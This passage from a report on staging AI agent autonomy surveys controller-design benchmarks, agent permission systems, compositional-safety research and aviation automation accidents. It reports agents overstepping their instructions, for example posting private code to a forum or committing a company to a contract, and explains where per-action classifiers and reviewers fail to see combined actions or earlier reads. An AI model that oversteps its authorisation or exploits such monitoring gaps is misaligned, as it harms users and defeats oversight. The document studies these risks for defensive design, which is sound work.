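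Failures in this benchmark are rarely dangerous, though. On systems with at least four variables, only 0.2% of Qwen's controllers became unstable, while 68.3% settled too far from the target. Qwen chose settings that were too weak. Its median proportional gain, which sets how strongly a PID controller reacts to the current error, was 8, compared with 78 for GPT. GPT also capped its controllers' output in 98% of its designs, compared with 21% for Qwen, and the caps let GPT use strong settings safely. A robot arm that stops short of its target may be a nuisance or cause an accident, depending on what is nearby, and the pass rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

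### Coupling had little effect on average

Coupling made much less difference than the number of variables. Across systems with two or more variables, the models passed 68.9% of the tasks with independent coordinates and 70.7% of those with coupled ones.

Some models showed larger effects than the average, and in opposite directions. Claude and Qwen did better on coupled systems than on independent ones (61.4% against 48.1% for Claude, and 52.2% against 43.1% for Qwen). DeepSeek did worse (47.5% against 55.6%). The other three models changed by less than five points. It isn't clear why coupling should help a model, and these results don't support a rule that treats every coupled system as riskier than every independent one.

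### A plant where coupling dominates

Shu and colleagues got a very different result on the four-tank plant. Their main model was Qwen3-14B, which is small enough to run on one workstation. A lower cost is again better.

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| No control | 22.7 |
| Model with only the scores of its earlier attempts | 29.7 |
| Model with a description of the coupling and advice | 16.9 |
| The same model's settings, refined by a numerical search | 12.0 |
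| Classical method, refined by the same search | 11.1 |

In the version that scored 16.9, the prompt included a description of which pump raised which level, advice to let one loop dominate, and an instruction to keep the pumps' movements smooth. All ten runs beat doing nothing by a wide margin. The classical method, virtual reference feedback tuning, still did better. It fits the controller's settings to data from a single experiment and doesn't use a language model.

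Shu and colleagues withdrew their claim that the model worked out for itself that one loop should dominate. Removing the advice from the prompt had left the results unchanged, which seemed to confirm the claim. But the prompt also contained an example of the answer format in which one loop's gain was 25 times the other's. When they replaced the example with equal numbers, again without the advice, none of five new runs came close to the earlier imbalance.

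Those five runs had an average cost of 13.9, better than the 16.9 with the lopsided example. Two of them found a more balanced solution that the original prompt had never produced, so the example had probably steered the model towards a decent but inferior answer. Information about the coupling still mattered. When the researchers supplied only the table of measured gains, without a written description, costs ranged from 18.6 to 27.1.

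In these experiments, the model's error was about 1.6 times the best known result on a plant with a single loop, 1.5 times on the four-tank plant, and 2.2 times on an artificial plant with three loops. The plants differ in too many other ways for these figures to show whether the model does worse as it controls more variables.

### Predicting where a model needs help

Shu and colleagues also tested whether the relative gain array could be used to predict which plants need help with structure, meaning guidance from a model or a classical method on how to divide the work among the loops. As a check, they counted how often a simple numerical search found good settings from ordinary starting values.

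| Plant | Relative gain | Successful searches | Did help with structure pay off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reactor, one loop | 1 | Not applicable | No |
| Two reactors in series | 1.88 | 7 of 7 | No |
| Artificial plant, three loops | −0.015 | 7 of 20 | Yes |
| Four tanks | −0.06 | 0 of 10 | Yes |

Plants needed more help the further their relative gain was from 1. This is encouraging for the proposal because an engineer can calculate the relative gain array from a few measurements before giving an agent any control.

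However, the controllers in the last two rows used the crossed pairings, whose relative gains are 1.04 and 1.06, not the values listed. By that measure, both plants look closer to ideal than the two reactors in series, which needed no help. The array may have usefully flagged plants where the obvious pairing is wrong, but it didn't measure how hard the remaining problem was. Four plants are also too few to show how often such a warning would be false.

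### Why the two tests disagree about coupling

In CoDyControlBench, each input pushes directly on its own coordinate, and the coupling comes from weaker forces between coordinates. A strong controller can overcome those forces one coordinate at a time. Zhou and colleagues give the full equations for one system with three weights. If we drop its nonlinear terms and hold its spring constants at their averages, its relative gains are about 1.2, within the range that engineers usually accept. The nonlinear terms change these gains as the weights move, but each input still acts on its own weight. In the four-tank plant, by contrast, each pump affects the opposite tank three to six times as strongly as its own.

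The tests also have different goals, since every coordinate in CoDyControlBench has the same target, while the targets in the four-tank test conflict. The models in CoDyControlBench received the system's equations, but the model that did worst on the tanks received only the scores of its previous attempts.

The tests are therefore compatible. CoDyControlBench compares systems with and without coupling but doesn't vary its strength, so it can't show what happens when cross-effects dominate. Together, the results suggest that a staged scheme should account for how strong the cross-effects are, whether the agent's goals conflict, and what the agent knows about the coupling, none of which a count of coupled variables measures.

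In both tests, the model designs a controller that an ordinary program then runs, so the model never operates the plant itself. A live agent could notice and correct problems, but it would also have to act in time and deal with the consequences of its earlier mistakes. Stronger models have come out since both tests, so the absolute success rates are out of date.

A later test of controller design shows that tasks can get harder without adding controlled variables. In *AI Control Scientist*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied a system's order, which is roughly the number of quantities needed to describe its state. Their agent system passed 98% of tasks on stable first- and second-order systems and 74% on higher-order ones. A numerical optimiser normally chose the exact settings. When the researchers had the language model choose them instead, success fell most on higher-order and unstable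 systems. Qwen's weak settings in CoDyControlBench suggest the same difficulty with choosing numbers. A better tool might fix this without any change to the agent's permissions.

### Following several instructions at once

Outside engineering, the closest evidence comes from tests in which a model must follow several instructions in one answer. As with coupled variables, one failure spoils the whole result, and the tests are large enough to show whether failures are related. However, an instruction is not a controlled variable, since a model writing an essay chooses every word no matter how many instructions it has.

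*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 rules, such as avoiding a letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and checked the answers with a program. With eight rules, the models followed each rule 40.7% of the time on average, but followed all eight only 5.7% of the time. Even the strongest model, GPT-5.5, followed all the rules less than half the time once there were seven.

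Most of this drop occurs because more rules give the models more chances to fail, but the models also got worse at each rule. The average success rate per rule was about 72% with one rule and fell by roughly 8% of its value with each added rule. Vasileva checked that the larger sets did not contain harder rules. This per-rule decline resembles the one Gemini showed on independent coordinates.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, found no such effect. They tested 14 models on conversations containing up to three formatting rules. Success per rule stayed between 33% and 40%, while success on all the rules together fell from 33.4% with one rule to 12.5% with three. If failures had been independent, success on all three would have been about 4%, so the failures tended to occur together. The result may differ from Vasileva's partly because Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong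 model could satisfy every rule in at least one of eight attempts, which removes the most difficult combinations.

In *Instruction Capacity* (2026), all five models broke at least one rule in nearly every answer when given 80 rules. This doesn't show that the rules interfered with one another, because even a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently, would satisfy all 80 in fewer than 2% of its answers.

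Evidence on whether instructions interfere with each other is mixed. Vasileva measured how often pairs of rules failed together, on a scale from 0 (the failures are unrelated) to 1 (they always coincide). The average was 0.067, and the highest values, around 0.5, came from rules that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that refers to that number. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested all 231 pairs from a set of instructions and set aside 15 that were logically impossible. About 12% of the rest failed together far more often than their separate failure rates predicted, although the paper's confidence interval, 4.6% to 11.6%, lies just below that figure.

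A few pairs can interact badly even when the average is close to zero. The same could be true of an agent's permissions. If only a few pairs of settings are dangerous together, the average amount of coupling will be a poor measure of the risk, and somebody will have to find those pairs.

Adding requirements gradually may help. *SWE-IF* (2025) compared giving models all their coding instructions at once with giving them over several turns. The models followed the instructions better over several turns, but their code was no more likely to work. With three or more instructions, most of the advanced models satisfied all of them less than half the time.

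### Whether agents notice coupling

There is some evidence that agents look for interactions before they act. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday assistant tasks, found that when a task involved interdependent services, agents mainly responded by taking more steps. It interprets this as a sign that agents recognise the need for extra coordination. But when the goal was only implied, agents tended to carry out a plausible plan for the wrong goal without visibly increasing their effort.

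Agents can also miss coupling altogether. *Dynamic Adaptation of the LLM Context for Generating Routines with Coupled Semantics* (2026) describes a frontier model that had to plan for a power cut affecting several hospitals, with the aim of treating as many patients as possible. The number treated depended on how the plan assigned surgical teams, divided the available energy and ordered the repairs. The model wrote four optimisation routines as if they were independent, so none accounted for the others' decisions. This single example doesn't show how often such mistakes happen.

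Checking the whole plan can catch some of these errors. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews tests of travel planning in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, met individual requirements fairly often but produced a fully valid itinerary only 0.6% of the time. Later reasoning models reached about 10%, and combining them with external programs that checked the plan raised this to about 65%. Those programs work because someone has already written down every requirement, including the ones that link one choice to another.

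## Can permissions that are safe one by one be unsafe together?

Unlike the programs that corrected travel plans, permission systems for AI agents rarely record how one choice restricts another. A typical permission covers one tool, one folder or one type of command, and the software checks each action against the permissions when the agent proposes it. This kind of check can let through two permitted actions that are harmful only in combination.

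### How coding agents grant permissions

Users of Anthropic's Claude Code can set deny rules that block an action, ask rules that require the user's approval, and allow rules that let an action run. The software applies them in that order, so a narrow allow rule can't create an exception to a broad deny rule.

A permission mode decides what happens to actions that no rule covers. Anthropic offers six modes:

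| Mode | What the agent can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the project folder and run commands that only read |
| Accept edits | Also edit files and run common file commands in that folder |
| Plan | Explore and propose changes, but not edit until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | Read, edit the project, and do whatever a second model, the classifier, approves |
| Don't ask | Read, and do what the user approved in advance; the software refuses the rest |
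| Bypass permissions | Almost anything |

In current versions, most interactive sessions start in auto mode. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then approves most reading and most edits inside the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which blocks actions such as deploying to production, deleting cloud storage in bulk or sending sensitive data outside. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode also suspends broad allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, because the classifier would otherwise never review those commands. Anthropic warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety".

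OpenAI controls its coding agent, Codex, with a sandbox mode that sets what the agent is technically able to do and an approval policy that sets when it must ask for permission. A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex has no network access and can usually touch only the current workspace. Users can choose whether Codex asks before any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never.

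A person or a reviewer agent can answer these requests. OpenAI gives the decision to a separate agent because the main agent is optimised to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI requires the sandbox, allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Most checks consider one action at a time

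The reviewer agent in OpenAI's *Auto-review* decides whether "a specific boundary-crossing action should run". According to OpenAI, it doesn't review actions that the sandbox already allows, so a series of individually permitted actions never reaches it. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents also checks each tool call separately.

Claude Code's rules have the same structure. A rule that restricts a tool's inputs can name only one input. In Anthropic's example, a user who wants to control both which model a helper agent uses and whether it works in isolation has to write two rules. The user can't write one rule that applies only to a particular combination. When the agent joins several commands in one line, the software checks each command separately and usually runs the line if all of them are allowed.

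A few permission rules cover combinations of actions. Claude Code, for example, asks the user for approval when one line both changes to another folder and runs a read-only command in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Each action is normally harmless alone, but git can run scripts stored in the new folder. This rule is a small check for coupling, which someone wrote after noticing that the two commands interact.

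One permission can also undo the limits on another. A user might restrict Claude Code's page-fetching tool to a single website, but this achieves little if the agent can also run shell commands that reach any address. Anthropic recommends a sandbox when such a limit has to hold. A sandbox also restricts combinations of permissions, though crudely. For example, an agent with no network access can't send out any file it has read.

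The automatic reviewers also get some history. Codex's reviewer receives a compact transcript. When Claude Code itself sends a request to the classifier, it includes the user's messages and the agent's earlier actions, but leaves out file reads, searches and tool results. Anthropic leaves out the results so that hostile text in a file or web page can't manipulate the classifier directly. The classifier could therefore detect that two commands are dangerous in sequence, but it may have no record that the agent has just read a confidential file. When a helper agent finishes, the classifier reviews its work as a whole, but by then the actions have already happened.

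OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, recommends reviewing each capability "alone and in combination". Its list of failures to test for includes approved capabilities that combine to produce an unintended business effect. In one example, an agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount are both within its limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a new contract. The guide says that tests of such combinations "should be first-class security tests", but it doesn't explain how to choose which combinations to test, and an agent with 20 permissions has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

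### A proof that separate checks are not enough

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that no set of separate checks can rule out this kind of failure. Spera describes a system by its capabilities (what it can do) and the rules by which some capabilities lead to others. In an ordinary directed graph, an arrow from u to v means that having u is enough to obtain v. A directed hypergraph also allows arrows that start from several capabilities at once. Such an arrow, called a hyperedge, is written (S, T) and means that a system with every capability in S gains every capability in T.

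The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything the system can eventually obtain if it starts with A. To compute it, begin with A, add the results of every hyperedge whose requirements are already in the set, and repeat until nothing new appears. Spera illustrates this with an agent that books a trip to Paris:

| Step | New capabilities | What unlocks them |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Interpret the request; read the user's profile | Given |
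| 1 | Search flights; search hotels; check visa rules | Interpreting the request |
| 2 | Find the best price | The profile and both searches, together |
| 3 | Book a flight | The price and the visa check, together |
| 3 | Book a hotel | The price |
| 4 | Issue an itinerary | Both bookings, together |
| 4 | Quote insurance | The flight booking |
| 4 | Recommend activities | The hotel booking |
| 5 | Offer a discounted package | Both bookings and the insurance, together |

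An agent that can interpret requests but can't read the user's profile stops after step 1, and one that can only read the profile never starts. Suppose a company forbids the agent to book flights but checks each permission separately. Interpreting requests and reading the profile both pass, but an agent with both permissions can still book one.

The theorem states this in general. Let F be the set of forbidden capabilities, and call a set A safe if cl(A) contains nothing in F. Then there are safe sets A and B whose union is unsafe. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden and the only hyperedge is ({u₁, u₂}, {f}):

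cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

This can't happen in an ordinary graph. Each arrow has a single starting point, so anything the combined set can reach is also reachable from A or B alone, and separate checks would find it. The hyperedge doesn't affect the result of checking u₁ alone or u₂ alone, so making either check more thorough doesn't help.

In the website agent example from the first section, u₁ is moving to 12 servers, u₂ is moving to 50 connections per server, and f is overloading the shared database. Giving each server its own database removes the hyperedge.

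However, the model assumes that capabilities only accumulate, so an extra capability can never make a system safer. It therefore leaves out the benefit of joint control in the same example, where an agent could safely run 15 servers because it could also lower the number of connections.

Every unsafe set therefore contains a minimal unsafe set, which would become safe if it lost any one member. With a complete list of minimal unsafe sets, an engineer could check a new combination of permissions by looking for a listed set inside it. To decide whether a given set belongs on the list, the engineer could run Spera's closure algorithm, which is fast, on the set and then on each version with one member missing. Spera states that this decision is coNP-complete, which would mean that no efficient method is likely to exist, but that appears to be a mistake. The harder problem is the length of the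 list, which can grow exponentially with the number of capabilities.

Spera concedes that security researchers have studied for decades how combined capabilities can give a user more power than intended. The paper's contribution is to apply this idea to AI agents. Spera has a commercial interest in the result, as an employee of the AI company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods, according to a footnote.

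Spera examined 900 records of agents using several tools, drawn from two public collections, to see how common joint requirements are. In 42.6% of the records, at least one step needed two or more capabilities together (47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other). Spera used an automatic rule to identify the joint requirements in the first collection, and had yet to repeat the analysis on two further collections. More importantly, these figures include harmless joint requirements, such as needing both a price and a visa check to book a flight, and most joint requirements are harmless.

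### Safe skills that form risky pairs

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for dangerous combinations in a real collection of skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. An agent can usually use all its installed skills in the same session, so it has their combined capabilities.

The researchers' method, SkillReact, scans each skill for eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over a network and using passwords or keys. It then looks for ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities. Of 1,520 skills from a public registry called ClawHub, 869 each contained a forbidden combination. The other 651 passed, which left 211,575 possible pairs. The scanner flagged 47,075 of these pairs, or 22.25%, because the two skills together had a forbidden combination that neither had alone.

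Most of these flags were false alarms. The scanner searches for patterns in text, so it can mistake a sentence in a skill's documentation for a capability. Wang and colleagues sampled 200 flags, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models assessed each flag, and a person then reviewed it. After weighting the combinations by how often they occurred, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of flags were real risks (confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). The most common combination, reading files and sending data out, was a real risk in only 2 of its 20 sampled flags.

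One pair can have several flags, so 18.2% is not the share of flagged pairs that are risky. Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that 4% of all pairs of individually safe skills are real risks. At that rate, ten of the 651 skills chosen at random would form 45 pairs, of which 1.8 on average would be risky. These estimates depend on a single human reviewer who saw the models' verdicts before deciding.

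The researchers tested only pairs of skills and suggest that larger groups could reveal more problems. For the ten combinations of capabilities their policy forbids, however, checking pairs is enough to catch every unsafe group. Three of these combinations involve three capabilities, but each contains a forbidden combination of two. Any group of skills that breaks the policy must therefore contain a skill or a pair of skills that breaks it on its own.

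### What an agent can reach and what it does

A risky pair of skills makes a harmful action possible, but the agent might not take it. Wang and colleagues gave nine models the same direct request for a forbidden action, nine times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted the whole action every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time. The other seven fell in between.

In a control experiment, they kept the request the same and changed only the skills described in the prompt. Six models had three attempts each:

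| Skills in the prompt | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the risky pair | 11 or 12 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The risky pair | 11 of 18 |

The risky pair didn't make the models more willing to comply. Wang and colleagues conclude that the installed skills determine which actions a model can take, while its disposition determines whether it takes them. The control supports the point about disposition, but the six models only wrote replies and had no working tools. They also received an explicit request, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent with a harmless task would use a dangerous combination by accident.

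*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that question by testing whether agents stay within their instructions when nothing forces them to. The researchers developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix but also posts private code in a forum reply. It needed to read the code and consult the forum, and nothing prevented it from posting the code there.

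Every task was run with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. The test environment was deliberately designed to leave the unauthorised actions possible. Agents took at least one of them in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across individual set-ups. A second model was used to classify the runs, and its labels for overstepping matched a person's in 97 of 100 cases.

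Zhang and colleagues' benchmark doesn't support their inference that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. They built the tasks from known failures and included pressures that might tempt an agent to overstep, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. On the other hand, the benchmark counts only the unauthorised actions they listed for each task, so it may miss others.

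The agents overstepped their instructions in 19.1% of the runs they completed. Set-ups with higher completion rates didn't have lower overstepping rates, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. This supports the proposal's claim that task success doesn't capture all of the risk, although three of the four models completed about 95% of tasks, leaving little variation to compare. The benchmark also doesn't vary how many permissions an agent has, so it can't show whether overstepping becomes more common as agents get more permissions.

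Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may have prevented some mistakes, or more cautious agents may ask more often. Either way, an organisation that relies on an agent's restraint would need far lower rates than these before giving the agent permissions that are dangerous together.

### A limit of two out of three

An alternative is to withhold some combinations altogether. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) does this to defend against prompt injection, in which text in an email or web page causes a model to follow an attacker's instructions. Until models can reliably detect such text, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in a session:

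- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An email assistant that can read untrusted messages, access private data and send email could be tricked by a hostile message into sending private emails to the attacker. To reduce this risk, its developer can let it read messages only from trusted senders, run it without access to private data, limit it to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. If the job needs all three abilities in one session, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check.

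An agent can sometimes change configuration during a session. For example, it might start out able to read untrusted web pages and communicate externally, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. Whether this is safe depends on whether an attack could still pass from the untrusted input to the private data and out again.

Meta's rule is the closest existing one to the proposal, because it restricts what an agent controls in combination, however difficult the task is. But it allows some pairs that others consider dangerous. For example, an agent may have both private data and external communication if its inputs are trustworthy. OpenAI warns that sensitive data and an external channel are already enough to make a leak possible, and Wang and colleagues forbid the same kind of pair.

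Agents can make mistakes even when their inputs are trustworthy. In matched tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when they encountered malicious instructions (17.6%). Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and that human approval fails if people confirm warnings without reading them.

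The Rule of Two also counts broad properties instead of the variables an agent controls. An agent has property C whether it can change one production setting or a thousand. The website agent works from trusted inputs on a sensitive system, so it has only B and C, and the rule would let it change both the servers and the connections.

### Policies for whole chains of tools

Some researchers have designed checks that consider all of an agent's tools together. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) argues that such checks are necessary because many weaknesses appear only when tools are used together. It cites tests of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities involved more than one tool.

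In their system, each tool has a policy that states how sensitive its data is, whether it can send data outside the organisation, and in which parts of the network it may run. Before a session starts, the software merges the policies of all the requested tools and keeps the strictest value of each property. If tool i handles data of sensitivity Cᵢ and may run in the network zones Zᵢ, the whole session has

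C = max(C₁, …, Cₙ)

Z = Z₁ ∩ … ∩ Zₙ

The software rejects the set of tools if no zone suits all of them, or if the set includes both confidential data and a tool that sends data outside. Adding a tool can only make the merged policy stricter.

A second check runs while the agent works. The software records the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has read and never lowers it during the session. Suppose an agent with a database tool and an upload tool reads public prices and then employee salaries. The software allows both queries, but when the agent tries to upload a file to an outside service, the software blocks the upload and ends the session. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, this check depends on what the agent has read.

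Schneider and colleagues tested the first check on 16 policies covering 32 tools. In the strict mode, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session. In the looser mode, a tool with lower clearance can handle sensitive data as long as the data stays inside the organisation.

| | Pairs of policies blocked | Groups of three blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Strict mode | 79.2% | 95.5% |
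| Looser mode | 42.5% | 60.5% |

Three tools can fail together even if every pair passes. If one tool may run in zones 1 and 2, another in 2 and 3, and another in 1 and 3, then each pair shares a zone but no zone is common to all three. Schneider and colleagues give this as a reason to check the full set, but it never happened in their own catalogue. In the strict mode, 25 groups of three passed, and the same number had pairs that all passed. In the looser mode, both numbers were 221. Groups of three were blocked at a higher rate than pairs only because they contain more pairs, so checking pairs would have blocked the same groups.

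The block rates depend on the catalogue, but they show how much useful work such a policy can prevent. The email policy was incompatible with all 15 others in both modes, so an agent that could send email couldn't also read a file or search the internal wiki. Schneider and colleagues accept these restrictions because an organisation can fix a policy that blocks too much, but can't take back leaked data. Their argument is weaker if people avoid the controls, and OpenAI warns that security measures that obstruct legitimate work can push users towards less governed alternatives.

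These policies also detect only the kinds of coupling their labels describe, which mainly concern where data can go. If the website agent's two settings had the same sensitivity level, ran in the same zone and sent nothing outside, the merged policy would approve both tools, and the agent could still overload the database.

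## What do aircraft and cars show about adding automation one axis at a time?

Aircraft and car makers have long introduced automation in steps that resemble the proposal. The simplest systems control one variable, later ones control two or more, and a person supervises the automation and does the rest. Accident records from both industries show how people cope when automated controls interact. The comparison with AI agents is loose, because most of these systems follow fixed rules and can't look up a shared limit or reconsider a plan.

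### Autopilots with one, two and three axes

An aeroplane can rotate in three ways. It rolls when one wing dips, pitches when the nose rises or falls, and yaws when the nose swings left or right. Pilots control these movements mainly with the ailerons on the wings, the elevator on the tail and the rudder on the tail fin. Autopilots differ in how many of these surfaces they can move, according to a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handbook for pilots.

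| Autopilot | What it moves | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Single-axis | Ailerons | Keeping the wings level or holding a heading |
| Two-axis | Ailerons and elevator | Also holding an altitude, climbing and descending |
| Three-axis | Ailerons, elevator and rudder | Also damping unwanted yaw |

Most autopilots in light aircraft have two axes, according to AVweb's *Transitioning To An Autopilot*. Those that can hold an altitude do it by adjusting the pitch, so altitude hold is not a third axis, though some pilots think it is. The number of axes is a count of inputs, like an agent's dimension of control, and one input can serve several purposes.

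Engine power is another input. Pilots of light aircraft usually set it by hand, while airliners have an autothrottle that can adjust it automatically.

An autopilot's or autothrottle's mode determines what it does with its input. Lateral modes use roll to hold a heading or follow a route. Vertical modes use pitch to hold an altitude, to climb or descend at a chosen rate, or to follow a radio beam down to the runway. A pilot can also arm a mode, which takes over automatically once the plane meets some condition.

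Armed modes save work but make the timing of a pilot's actions matter. The FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter on autopilots, describes a climb in which the pilot engages the vertical speed mode and arms the altitude mode. Near the chosen altitude, the autopilot goes through a short capture phase and then levels off. If the pilot changes a setting during that phase, the autopilot usually cancels the capture and the plane climbs past the altitude, though the same change a minute earlier might have been harmless.

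### Why pitch and engine power are coupled

A plane's altitude and speed draw on the same supply of energy. The FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* adds the energy of height, mgh, to the energy of motion, ½mV², where m is the plane's mass, g is gravity, h is altitude and V is airspeed. Dividing the total by the plane's weight gives its energy height:

E = h + V²/2g

Energy height is the altitude a plane would reach if it traded all its speed for height. A plane at 6,000 feet and 100 knots has about the same energy height, 6,500 feet, as one at 4,000 feet and 240 knots.

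Energy height rises when the engines' thrust, T, exceeds the drag, D. If W is the plane's weight, then

(T − D)V/W = dh/dt + (V/g) dV/dt

The first term on the right is the rate of climb, and the second reflects the change in speed. The throttle mainly sets the left side of the equation, and the elevator divides that total between the two terms on the right, so neither control sets altitude or speed by itself.

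Suppose an airliner is descending at 1,200 feet per minute, with its engines idling and its speed steady at 137 knots. The pilot raises the nose to slow the descent to 700 feet per minute but leaves the engines idling. The plane now gets less energy from losing altitude, so it has to make up the difference by losing speed. By the equation above, it starts to slow by about 0.7 knots every second.

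Either the elevator or the throttle can hold the speed. In a climb at fixed power, the autopilot can hold it by raising or lowering the nose, without controlling the rate of climb. On the approach to a runway, the elevator has to keep the plane on the descent path, so the throttle has to hold the speed. Changing the vertical mode can therefore change what the throttle controls, even if nobody touches the throttle. In control theory terms, it changes which input is paired with which output, the choice that the relative gain array is meant to guide.

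Two settings that are each safe in normal use can also be dangerous together. Engines can safely idle during a descent, and an autopilot can safely hold altitude at cruising power. But the FAA warns that if the plane levels off and the pilot doesn't restore power, the autopilot will keep raising the nose to hold altitude until the plane stalls, meaning its wings no longer produce enough lift. Testing altitude hold only at cruising power wouldn't reveal this problem.

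### Losing track of the mode

In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots worked with automated flight systems. They collected pilots' accounts of being surprised by the automation, then observed 20 pilots in a simulator. The pilots generally managed routine tasks, but many had gaps in their understanding of how the modes interacted, and some lost track of which mode was active. These problems were most common in unusual situations with little time to think. In a 1995 paper, *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods argued that automatic mode changes create a new kind of error, in which a pilot fails to notice that the mode has changed, in addition to the existing risk of doing the wrong thing for the current mode.

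A working group of the FAA and the aviation industry found in 2013 that mode confusion was still occurring. It recommended better training in the short term and equipment with fewer and simpler modes in the longer term. Simplifying the modes can make the automation easier to supervise without removing any of the inputs it controls.

Warnings help, but people can come to depend on them. Regulators required altitude alerts on commercial jets in the early 1970s, after a growing number of planes had strayed from their assigned altitudes. The alerts reduced the total number of deviations, according to the FAA, but some pilots began to listen for the alert instead of watching the altitude, so nothing else prevented the error when they missed it.

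### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall at San Francisco International Airport while trying to land. Three of its 291 passengers died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, sets out the sequence in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*:

1. About 14 nautical miles from the runway, the plane was slightly above the correct descent path. The crew accepted an instruction to maintain 180 knots until 5 miles out, but managed the descent badly and were well above the path when they got there.
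2. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change. The plane was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so the automation started a climb instead.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it doesn't control the speed. Nobody in the cockpit noticed the change.
4. The pilot lowered the nose. At 500 feet, the plane was only slightly above the path and its speed had just fallen to the correct 137 knots. However, the engines were still idling, and it was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when it needed about 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing at this point.
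5. The plane sank below the path and continued to slow down. The crew realised at about 200 feet that it was too low and too slow, but didn't try to climb away until it was below 100 feet. By then it couldn't.

At 500 feet, the danger was apparent from the speed, the descent rate and the engine setting taken together. Neither the speed nor the height would have looked alarming on its own. The aircraft was at the correct speed, 137 knots, only for a moment as it slowed.

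The modes also interacted in ways that were hard to predict. In flight level change mode, the autopilot holds the speed by adjusting the pitch, while the autothrottle sets the power for a climb or descent. Once the pilot had disconnected the autopilot and the autothrottle had gone into HOLD, no automatic system was holding the speed. Switching off both flight directors, which generate the steering cues on the pilots' displays, would have restored automatic speed control, according to the aviation news service AIN's *Asiana 214*.

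The 777's autothrottle can also switch itself back on when the plane gets too slow, but not when it is in HOLD. Even the instructor who had taught the captain's class didn't understand this exception, according to a participant in the NTSB's final board meeting on the crash, whose account Informa Markets published. Four years after the crash, the same participant asked a United Airlines 777 captain about it and got the wrong answer.

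The NTSB's probable cause includes only errors by the crew, who mismanaged the descent, unintentionally turned off the automatic speed control, failed to monitor the speed, and waited too long to abandon the landing. The board listed the complexity of the automation as a contributing factor because Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described it inadequately. The other contributing factors were poor communication between the pilots, inadequate training in visual approaches, inadequate supervision by the instructor on board, and fatigue. In the presentation *Operational Factors*, NTSB staff noted that Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and concluded that the pilot flying was experienced but lacked critical flying skills.

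Boeing disputed the finding about complexity, according to Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214*. Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed but argued that the autothrottle should have continued to control it. KQED reported that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem. WGBH quoted Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, as saying that designers trying to compensate for human unreliability had "unwittingly created opportunities for new error types".

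The crash supports the case for joint trials, because a pilot could know how to use the autopilot and the autothrottle separately without knowing how a change to one would affect the other. But it also supports the simpler lesson that crews need to watch the airspeed, since doing so could have prevented the crash even if the crew didn't understand the modes. A single accident also can't show how often such interactions cause trouble.

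### Levels of driving automation

Cars have fewer controls to automate than aircraft. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016:

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Controls either steering or speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
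| 2 | Controls both steering and speed | Watches the road, ready to take over at any time |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Takes over when the system requests it |
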